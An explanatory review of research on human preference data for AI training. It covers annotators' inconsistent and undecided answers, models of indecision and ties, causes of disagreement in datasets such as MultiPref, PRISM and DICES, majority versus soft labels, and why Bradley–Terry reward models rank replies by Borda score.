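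The choices themselves rarely show which kind of change has happened. Some participants in the kidney study came to rely more on the one feature they cared about most. If they were tired and looking for a shortcut, their earlier answers are the better ones to train on. If they worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, the later answers are better.

Participants who kept weighing many features and contradicting themselves pose a similar problem. Their views may not have formed yet, which would be a reason to keep asking. Or they may have thought that such a serious decision deserved a fresh look each time. In that case, the researchers suggest that a developer could train on their current answers while pointing out the inconsistencies to them.

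Developers still have to decide why people's answers change when they choose a training method. Some methods give more weight to recent answers, which makes sense if people are learning, while others are designed to tolerate noisy answers, which makes sense if the changes are arbitrary. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses how AI systems change what people want, and two of its standards for acceptable change also suit contradictory answers. The person should endorse the change on reflection, and the change should have a sound basis in what they know. A developer could test for both by showing a rested respondent their two answers and the relevant facts, then asking which answer they stand by and why.

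This would be better than automatically taking the latest answer, but it would not be conclusive. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. Asking someone repeatedly could therefore produce a stable preference that did not exist before. People's explanations can also be wrong, as the kidney study suggested.

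Which answer should count also depends on why the developer asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence about some fact, or having authority to decide as representatives of the public. If annotators are extending the designers' judgment, the developer should prefer the answer that applies the designers' standards more faithfully. If they are providing evidence, the developer should prefer whichever answer came from better information and closer attention, even if the person has since abandoned it. If they have authority, the developer has much less freedom to choose the earlier answer just because it seems wiser.

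The paper recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. When a respondent changes their mind, a developer could then check the new opinion if it is about whether a medical reply is accurate, but defer to it if it is about how bluntly an assistant should deliver bad news.

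## How can a model represent someone who is undecided or torn?

If an annotator can't rank a blunt medical reply against a reassuring one but has to choose, her answer looks the same as one from someone with a clear preference. To record her difficulty, a developer has to change the question and then the model that turns answers into scores.

### Questions that let hesitation show

| Change to the question | What it separates | What stays hidden |
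|---|---|---|
| Offer "no opinion" | People with no view from people with a weak one | Whether they would form a view if they thought about it |
| Offer "flip a coin" | People who want chance to decide from people who want one option to win | Why they would rather not choose |
| Offer both "equally good" and "can't compare" | Indifference from conflict | Which values conflict |
| Repeat the question within a session and in later sessions | Momentary lapses from gradual change | What caused the change |
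| Reword the question | Views about the content from reactions to the phrasing | Which wording is the better guide |
| Ask how strong the preference is | Narrow preferences from clear ones | Whether two people use the scale in the same way |
| Ask what change would make the options equal | The exact terms on which someone trades one feature for another | Whether the person would stick to those terms in a real choice |
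| Ask for reasons in the person's own words | Different rules that lead to the same choice | Influences the person isn't aware of |

"No opinion" and "flip a coin" are different answers, because someone may firmly believe that two patients have an equal claim to a kidney and that a coin toss is the only fair way to decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked language models to choose between patients and tried several third options, including "Flip a coin" and "Both patients deserve the kidney".

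Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, suggest asking people to fill in a missing feature so that they have no preference between two patients. This would show the point at which a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but the researchers note that people's answers to such questions can differ from the choices they make when asked to pick a patient directly.

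### What people do when they can flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how people's answers change when they can flip a coin instead of choosing. They showed people 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of child dependents. One group of 60 had to choose a patient from each pair. Another group of 62 could flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

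Discarding the coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, did not reproduce the split from a forced choice. The more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the forced votes, but 89% when the researchers discarded coin flips and 77% when they split them. If people hesitated only between options they consider equivalent, as researchers often assume, a developer could use either method and get the forced-choice split. The researchers' significance test treats the votes as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

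If the people who could flip a coin were otherwise like those who had to choose, the ones who flipped would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced. They apparently leaned the same way as everyone else but didn't think their leaning should decide who was chosen. On one question, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, yet 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin did so. In another example from McElfresh and colleagues, the patients differed only in whether they had three or four drinks a week. People overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could.

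### Turning reasons for hesitation into scores

McElfresh and colleagues drew on philosophy, psychology and economics to build five models of when a person hesitates:

- The options are too similar, so the gap between their utilities is below some threshold.
- The options are too different, so the gap is above a threshold. This seems odd, and the researchers included it for completeness.
- Both options are bad, with utilities below a threshold.
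- Both options are good, with utilities above a threshold.
- The options conflict, because neither beats the other by enough on every feature.

Each model gives a score S to each of the three possible answers. Random error then disturbs the scores, and the person gives the answer that comes out highest. Under a standard assumption about the error,

P(coin) = exp(S_coin) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B) + exp(S_coin))

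The models differ in how they set the scores. In the "both bad" model, the scores for A and B are their utilities, and the score for the coin is the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 2, and a respondent compares two good medical replies with utilities of 5 and 4, and two poor ones with utilities of 0 and −1. The gap is one point in both cases, but she chooses the coin 4% of the time for the good replies and 84% of the time for the poor ones. If the developer discards the coin flips, she picks the better reply in 73% of the remaining answers in both cases, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a one-point gap.

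Forcing her to choose loses different information. McElfresh and colleagues assume that an undecided person forced to choose either picks at random or thinks again until one option wins. If she picks at random when undecided, she chooses the better of the good replies 72% of the time, but the better of the poor replies only 54% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that 54% would give a gap of about 0.14 points between the poor replies. The developer would conclude that she sees almost no difference between them, when she actually finds both unacceptable.

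### Which explanation predicted best?

In a second study, each participant judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. One group of 132 people could flip a coin, and another group of 132 could not. The researchers left out 26 people who could have flipped a coin but never did.

They assumed that a patient's utility was a weighted sum of the three features. For each person and each model, they found the weights and threshold that made 20 of the person's answers most probable, then tested the fitted model on the other 20. They compared the five models with a standard logistic model, random answers and a small neural network. The table covers the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, and the last column shows the paper's median log-likelihoods converted into probabilities.

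| Model | Number of people it predicted best | Typical probability it gave to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 30 | 32% |
| Too similar | 29 | 43% |
| Both good | 22 | 44% |
| Too different | 11 | 41% |
| Both bad | 8 | 41% |
| Standard logistic | 5 | 41% |
| Random answers | 1 | 33% |
| Conflict | 0 | 39% |

No single reason for hesitation fits everyone. But the best indecision models were only slightly better than the logistic model, and with only 20 test answers per person, some models must have ranked first for a person by luck. The neural network predicted best for more people than any other model, yet for the typical person it did no better than random answers. It typically gave a probability of 96% to the answers it had trained on, so it had largely memorised them.

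The conflict model's failure is surprising because a clash between values is perhaps the most familiar reason for feeling torn. But the failure doesn't rule out conflict as a reason for hesitation. The model is very strict, predicting a clear choice only when one patient is better on every feature, and McElfresh and colleagues present it as just one way to model conflict.

They also found that the "too similar" and "too different" models beat the logistic model among people who had to choose, with typical probabilities of about 63% and 58%. They take this as evidence that indecision affects choices even when people can't express it. But the result may instead come from how these two models score options. They score each option by its lead over the other, which doubles the gap between the two scores. Because the researchers limited the feature weights to between −1 and 1, the doubling may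 have let these models represent more decisive people. The "both good" and "both bad" models don't double the gap, and they did no better than the logistic model.

For groups, the task was to predict the next answer of a randomly chosen member. The researchers tried mixtures, including one of two submodels, each with its own weights and reason for indecision. Among 20 representatives who could flip a coin, this mixture tied for best with the single "both good" model. For the wider population, the researchers trained the models on 100 people's answers. The neural network did best there, presumably because it now had enough data, and the mixture did no better than the single "too similar" model.

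### Ties

A simpler approach is to add a tie as a third outcome to the Bradley–Terry model. In Roger Davidson's 1970 version, one extra parameter sets how common ties are. If that parameter is 1, options with equal scores tie a third of the time, and options whose scores differ by three tie 18% of the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds this model and a similar one into direct preference optimisation.

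*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the plain Bradley–Terry model often gives quite different scores to videos that people judged equal. Training on the ties brings these scores closer together. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits, but without a dataset in which people had marked the ties themselves.

Tie models don't capture why an annotator marked a tie. They make the probability of a tie depend only on the gap between the two replies' scores, so they would have to predict as many ties for the good medical replies as for the poor ones. They also suit indifferent annotators much better than torn ones. If an annotator marks a tie because one reply is far more honest and the other far kinder, training will pull the replies' scores together as if she saw little difference between them.

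### Several utilities in one person

A model can also give one person more than one utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, imagine someone who has two utility functions and must choose between options that the functions rank differently. She combines the functions using a weight that shifts a little each time she decides.

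For example, an annotator might split her weight between honesty and kindness, giving honesty 50% on average but typically varying by about 10 percentage points. Reply A beats reply B by one point on both values, so she always picks A. Reply C beats reply D by five points on honesty but loses by three on kindness. C's average advantage is also one point, but she picks D about 11% of the time, whenever her weight on honesty falls below 37.5%. Her values haven't changed, yet Benavoli and colleagues show that she looks like someone who makes errors, and the errors seem larger where her values conflict.

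A model can represent someone who is undecided or torn with a probability distribution over her utilities. This distribution can also give a system a reason to check with her before acting. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a person's choices are noisy, a system with a single best guess about her utility never does better by deferring to her. In 1,000 simulations, such a system never deferred, while systems that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

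However, the distribution can mean that her weights shift or that the developer hasn't seen enough of her answers. More data will reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. The distribution also gives every pair a probability, so it predicts that she will choose C over D 89% of the time even if she would say she can't rank them.

A set of utilities avoids this by ranking one reply above another only if every utility in the set does. Suppose the annotator considers any weight on honesty between 30% and 70% reasonable. A still beats B at every weight, but C's advantage over D ranges from −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the model ranks neither above the other. Improving either reply by a tenth of a point doesn't change this, so the model passes the small-improvement test for gaps in preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a single reward score can't represent gaps that come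 from values on different scales.

A set does not record how often she would choose C if she had to, so it can't predict forced choices. It also doesn't determine which of the two replies a system should give when it has to give one. And if the set is too wide, the model will contain almost no preferences.

### A separate score for each value

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each option separately on each value. Respondents can prefer either option, call them equivalent or call them incomparable. "Incomparable" becomes more likely as the gap between the two options' scores varies more from one value to another. A and B have the same gap on both values, so the model adds nothing to the score for "incomparable". C and D have the same average gap as A and B, but their gaps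 differ between the values, so the model adds about 5.7 points at a sensitivity setting of 1. With only one value and no "incomparable" answer, the model becomes Davidson's tie model. If the "equivalent" answer is also removed, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

This extra detail makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more values, any model that treats the four answers sensibly loses convexity, so a fit that beats all nearby alternatives is no longer guaranteed to be the best overall. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the share of "incomparable" answers, so it is loosest for the people this model is meant to represent.

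The separate scores may also not match values that anyone would recognise. With two values, a developer can't tell from the answers which score stands for honesty and which for kindness. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores predict the same answers. The developer could ask about each value separately, but those answers wouldn't show how the person trades one value off against another.

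Drago and colleagues assume that "incomparable" always reflects a conflict between values, although they acknowledge that it can also come from an ambiguous question or missing information. Their demonstration uses a simulated grid world, so it doesn't show whether real respondents would use the four answers as intended.

### Giving recent answers more weight

If a person's preferences change, a model can give less weight to their older answers. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this in a version of direct preference optimisation. In tests, this version beat the standard method on datasets with large built-in preference changes and matched it on datasets with none.

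These tests use changes in preference that the model is supposed to follow. If someone answers questions in five sessions and each session counts half as much as the next, the last session gets 52% of the total weight, even if the person was tired by then. Discounting older answers also loses information about people who are permanently torn, because it treats their latest answer as a change of mind.

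### What people say while they decide

Most of these methods still need a formula for utility, and researchers often use a linear one. In a linear model, each extra unit of a feature adds a fixed amount to a patient's score, regardless of the patient's other features. Keswani and colleagues examined this assumption by interviewing 20 people in the United States in 2024. Each participant explained three choices between kidney patients. The first pair differed on two features that the participant had just called relevant, and each patient was favoured by one of them. The other two pairs came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, where they had produced unstable answers.

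Some participants' reasoning roughly resembled a linear model. Four gave each patient points and compared the totals, and many said weighting features was the strategy closest to their own. They could say which features mattered more, but not how much more.

Other participants made decisions in ways that a linear model can't represent. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two, while a linear model has to give the second dependent as much weight as the first. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, but a linear model's weights are fixed.

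One participant put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. A rule like this can produce a cycle. Suppose "close" means within three years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 17 and has one, and C would gain 14 and has two. Someone following the rule would choose B over A and C over B, because in each pair the years are close and the chosen patient has more dependents. But they would choose A over C, because a six-year difference is not close. No model that gives each patient a fixed score can reproduce all three choices, so a developer who relied on one would have to treat at least one choice as an error, even though the person applied the rule correctly each time.

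During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant but later used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. People who fill in missing details differently each time can contradict themselves even if their values stay the same.

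Keswani and colleagues didn't fit models to these choices, and three choices per person would have been too few to do so. The interviews are therefore evidence against linear models as descriptions of how people decide, but a linear model could still predict most choices well. Participants' explanations may also be inaccurate, and some participants may have changed their minds because they had to explain their choices.

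Keswani and colleagues suggest models that apply a person's own rules first and use a linear score only when the rules don't settle the matter. A more flexible model could memorise a small set of answers, however, as the neural network did in McElfresh and colleagues' study. Keswani and colleagues also propose adding short interviews to surveys. An interview could reveal what kind of rule a person uses, and the survey answers would then only need to supply a few numbers, such as how many years count as "close".

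## Why do people disagree, and what do merged labels hide?

Annotators with perfectly stable preferences can still disagree with one another. Ten people judging the two replies to the tired user might split six to four for any of several reasons, and what the developer should do depends on the reason.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous item | The user's message has two sensible readings, and each reply answers one of them | Rewriting the item, or instructions on how to treat unclear requests |
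| Underspecified instructions | Nobody told annotators whether a long reply should lose marks | Better instructions |
| Different readings of a criterion | "Helpful" means informative to one annotator and comforting to another | Better instructions, usually with separate questions for each meaning |
| Different experience or expertise | A nurse notices a dangerous omission that others miss | More respondents with the relevant knowledge, or several objectives if experience has shaped what people want |
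| Different values | Annotators agree about what each reply does but weigh honesty and kindness differently | Several objectives, or an open decision about whose view prevails |
| Carelessness | An annotator clicks without reading | More respondents, or screening |

Asking more people corrects only random mistakes. Suppose one reply really is better and careless annotators pick it 80% of the time. A majority vote of five annotators picks it 94% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen more than 99%. But if 60% of people sincerely prefer one reply and 40% the other, a larger sample only measures that split more precisely.

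### Causes of disagreement in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs. The paper calls a pair contested if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had a strong preference. Contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

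They then read samples of the contested pairs and noted the likely causes. One pair can have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
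| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

In one case, annotators disagreed over two answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. A developer could get annotators to agree about such pairs by telling them to prefer short replies, but this would replace their taste with the developer's. A setting that lets users choose the length would serve both people who prefer long replies and people who prefer short ones.

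Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences instead of annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the scheme has no category for careless annotation. The "errors" row covers mistakes in the model's reply that some annotators missed or forgave. Almost any two replies differ in length or layout, so the researchers could easily have mistaken random clicking for a preference about style. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes of disagreement (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

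The study's tests of reward models don't depend on this classification. If a reward model could detect contested pairs, it would give their two replies similar scores. The researchers compared contested pairs with pairs that people agreed on, and measured how often the contested pair had the smaller gap between scores. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bradley–Terry models were right 44–49% of the time, and two larger published reward models were right 40% and 49% of the time.

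Models trained on every annotator's answer did about as badly as models trained on majority labels, so merging the labels before training was not the only problem. In theory, an even split among annotators should pull the two replies' scores together, but a reward model has to score new replies from their text alone. Contested pairs may often contain strikingly different replies, and those differences could push the scores apart. Models that predict a spread of scores for each reply did better, and the versions the researchers propose reached 58–65%.

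Developers also use language models as judges to compare AI systems, and the judge in this study was just as decisive. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs with a clear human favourite. When people were divided over whether a system should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A system that refuses whenever a sizeable group objects would therefore lose points on questions that people disagree about.

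### Different people, different answers

Annotators' backgrounds may explain some of these conflicts. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in data that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had collected for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Kirk's team recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and surveyed them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything, but let them choose the specific topics. In the first round of each conversation, participants rated up to four replies on a slider, without guidelines on what made a reply good.

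In the survey, people largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores of 86–89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether an AI system should reflect their own values, which scored 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models also changed with who was rating them. One model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and another fell seven places among those from Asia. However, random samples of 100 participants produced quite different rankings too, so some of these shifts could be chance. People in different regions also asked about different things, which could have affected the rankings. Kirk and colleagues partly address this by looking at near-identical prompts, including one cluster in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Differences between people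 remained, but the participants saw replies from different sets of models.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular model in the US sample came first 45% of the time when its reply was on offer, compared with 25% if people had picked at random from four replies. Some of the shortfall from 100% must come from models answering some prompts well and others badly, not from differences in taste.

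In another analysis, simulated panels chose a model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose one with worse average ratings. Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to do slightly better for the US sample as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the white panels.

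PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. PRISM's breadth also means that few people rated the same reply. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead collects many people's ratings of each conversation. In the part of the study that the researchers analyse most closely, 123 people in the United States all rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. About 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

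In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In nearly all of these cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and most of the crowd considered it safe. A developer who kept only the crowd's majority label would not know whether 5% or 45% of raters shared the experts' concern.

The role of demographic groups is less clear. Latine raters agreed most with one another on one measure, and white raters did on two others. Multiracial raters agreed least on those two, but there were only 13 of them. These figures measure agreement within groups, so they don't show that one group disagrees with another. Aroyo and colleagues report that some demographic traits matter more than others, and acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error. A balanced panel makes a developer less likely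 to miss a group's view, but someone's age or ethnicity is a poor substitute for asking what they think.

### When experts disagree

Asking experts is an obvious response to disagreement about safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. Four language models wrote the replies, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote each one. They practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

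The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight criteria. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a reply made the limits of AI clear. One of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview afterwards that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores would give those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist gave them.

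Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, because the psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies. This is only partly convincing, because better instructions can remove misunderstandings and expose conflicts of values. The scoring guide could have asked separately whether the reply mentions that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on both. They might still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, but the developer would have known what the dispute was about.

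Weaknesses in the study also make the disagreement hard to interpret. The reliability score falls if one rater is stricter throughout, even if that person ranks the replies in the same order as everyone else. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so some of the variation may be one person's inconsistency. The paper is also unclear about the harm scores. It first describes 5 as the best score on every criterion, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm when it argues that the strictest psychiatrist had a coherent outlook.

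According to the abstract, replies about suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in the detailed results, replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations were marginally more divisive. Replies about suicide divided the psychiatrists more than replies about ADHD did, but the difference in average deviation was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale. The study had three raters, so it shows that qualified people can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

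### Different splits, the same label

Suppose 100 annotators judge two pairs of replies. They favour reply A by 51 to 49 in the first pair and by 99 to 1 in the second. A majority label records only that A won, so the two pairs look identical. A soft label preserves the difference because it records the share of annotators who chose each reply.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | A |
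| Soft label | 51% A, 49% B | 99% A, 1% B |
| Bradley–Terry score gap that fits the soft label | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| Chance that most of five new annotators choose A, if the population splits the same way | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| Annotators whose answer the majority label discards | 49 | 1 |

If a developer trains on the majority labels alone, neither label limits how far the reward model widens the gap between the scores. The first pair's label is also close to arbitrary, because a different group of five annotators would have chosen B almost half the time.

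Majority labels were standard in language research for decades. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank trace how researchers moved away from them. Early tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, seemed to have one correct answer, so researchers treated disagreement as noise. This became harder to defend when they began labelling hate speech or humour. They even found systematic disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another, which they had considered an objective question. Many researchers now treat variation in labels as information and distinguish it from errors such as misclicks and misread instructions.

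Soft labels still hide who disagreed. Suppose 100 annotators split 60 to 40 on each of ten prompts. The same 40 people might be in the minority every time, or the minority might rotate so that each person is in it four times. The soft labels would be identical in both cases, but in the first, the developer has built a system that keeps ignoring the same people. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs annotator-level data, which links each answer to an anonymous identifier for the person who gave it.

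Such data also let researchers study new questions later. *Diverging Preferences* could examine HelpSteer2 only because the dataset's creators supplied the individual annotations. Their original release gave average scores and left out the pairs with high disagreement. *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses PRISM's individual profiles and ratings to study personalised training. Neither study could have recovered these individual records from merged labels.

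### Replies that both sides would accept

A forced choice can make people look more divided than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so a reply could reasonably give either year. If one annotator picks the 1957 reply and another picks the 1963 reply, the data show a conflict, even if both would accept either reply.

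The researchers tested how often this happens by letting people approve as many replies as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants judged replies to 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. They accepted more than one reply in 225 of 321 cases (70%). For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies each had majority approval. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. A method that kept only the most widely accepted reply would have discarded the second one.

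Chua and colleagues suggest that the discarded replies reflect different cultural frames, but the 79% figure doesn't show this. Participants approved 65% of all replies. If they had approved each reply independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved replies. The figure therefore mainly reflects how readily people approved replies when they could approve several.

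In 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more replies tied for the most approvals, so any method that picks one winner would have had to break the tie. Recruiting more people would settle some of these ties, but it wouldn't reveal that people found the losing replies acceptable. To learn that, a developer would have to ask a question that lets people say so.

### The case for merging

Collecting many answers per item is expensive, and most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. Aroyo and colleagues kept the answers of 104 raters, who each judged the same 350 conversations. With five raters per conversation, the same number of judgments would have covered 7,280 conversations, which would be more useful for many purposes.

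This is a reason to collect fewer answers, but not to discard the ones a developer has. A developer who pays five annotators spends almost nothing extra to store all five answers. Developers could also start with three annotators per item and add more only where those three disagree. This would miss some contested items, since three people would agree by chance on a quarter of the items that split the population evenly.

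Merging labels can also remove noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that merging works when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, have stable views and answer a well-designed question. They think many comparisons between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one meet these conditions. The few dissenting answers in such cases are mostly slips, and a developer who preserved them as minority opinions would teach the model to reproduce mistakes.

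Small samples make soft labels unreliable too. Five annotators will split three to two in favour of A about 32% of the time if 51% of the population prefers A, and about 20% of the time if 80% does, so one such split is weak evidence of which population the developer is sampling. A majority label from the same five people is no more informative, and it hides the uncertainty. A developer who keeps the individual answers can look for patterns across many items.

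Privacy is a stronger reason to merge labels. An anonymous identifier offers limited protection when it links someone's age, religion and country to conversations about abortion or their family. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identities with codes, checked for personal information and prohibited users of the data from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. A developer could publish only distributions and restrict access to the individual records. Deleting those records would be safer still, but then no one could check whether the same people's preferences keep losing out.

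A system usually has to give one reply, even when people disagree. Xu, Santosh and Plank offer the example of courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also publish dissenting opinions. A developer could likewise choose one reply and record the objections, so that others can challenge the choice and the developer can revisit it.

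## What does standard training do with conflicting answers?

A developer can keep every annotator's answer and still lose the disagreement in training, because a Bradley–Terry reward model gives each reply a single score. Training resolves conflicting answers with the Borda count, a voting rule that perhaps nobody chose. The fitted rewards rank replies by Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer a reply to a randomly drawn alternative.

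### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case of a single prompt. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer reply y to reply z, let r(y) be the reward for reply y, and let S(r(y) − r(z)) be the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

1. At the best fit, no small change to a single reward can improve the fit. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

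   average over z of S(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

   where z is a random reply from the pool that the developer compares.
2. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y. The model therefore gets each reply's average right, even if it gets every single pair wrong.
3. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. So if one reply has a higher Borda score than another, it must also have a higher reward.

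The proof counts a reply drawn against itself as a tie. The figures below leave those draws out, which doesn't change the order.

Among the hundred people whose majorities form a cycle, reply A gets 67% against B and 35% against C, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 0.51. B scores 0.505 and C scores 0.485. The best-fitting rewards are nearly equal, at about 0.03 for A, 0.01 for B and −0.04 for C.

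| Comparison | People who prefer the first reply | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 67% | 50.3% |
| B against C | 68% | 51.3% |
| C against A | 65% | 48.3% |

A developer who saw only the fitted model would wrongly conclude that people hardly distinguish the three replies. The model also predicts the wrong winner between C and A.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits the result about rankings to Anderson and colleagues in 2009 and to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who applied it to human feedback on AI systems in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

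### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the developer knows the true split for every pair of replies and can set each reply's reward independently. In practice, annotators judge only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and one neural network has to score every reply to every prompt.

It also assumes that a best fit exists. If everyone prefers one reply to all the others, raising its reward always improves the fit, so there is no best value. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on large rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, each reply's predicted win rate differs from its actual win rate by an amount proportional to its reward, but the replies are still in Borda order.

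The result is best read as describing what a reward model would learn if it fully optimized the training objective. A real reward model may not learn this, and some of the ways it can fail are worse than the Borda count itself.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a momentary lapse, and which of two criteria the annotator was applying. The term therefore covers both disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person, and the theorem applies to both. Fitting the reward model amounts to taking a Borda count over whatever mixture of people, moods and criteria produced the answers.

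Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of satisfaction when a reply mentions the grant and the other 20% gain twenty units. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 units, but only 20% of users prefer a reply that mentions it to one that doesn't. Standard training therefore gives the reply that mentions it a reward about 1.4 points lower. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained two thousand units, because a comparison records only which reply a person preferred.

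The researchers also tested a case of hidden context in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't told which criterion produced which label. The researchers trained reward models on each set of comparisons and on both together, then checked how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

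| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the helpfulness labels removed much of the protection the harmlessness labels gave. This shows that merging criteria has a downside, but it isn't evidence for the Borda count in particular, since almost any way of averaging the two criteria would produce a model somewhere in between. The researchers propose learning a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score.

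### Broadly acceptable or bland?

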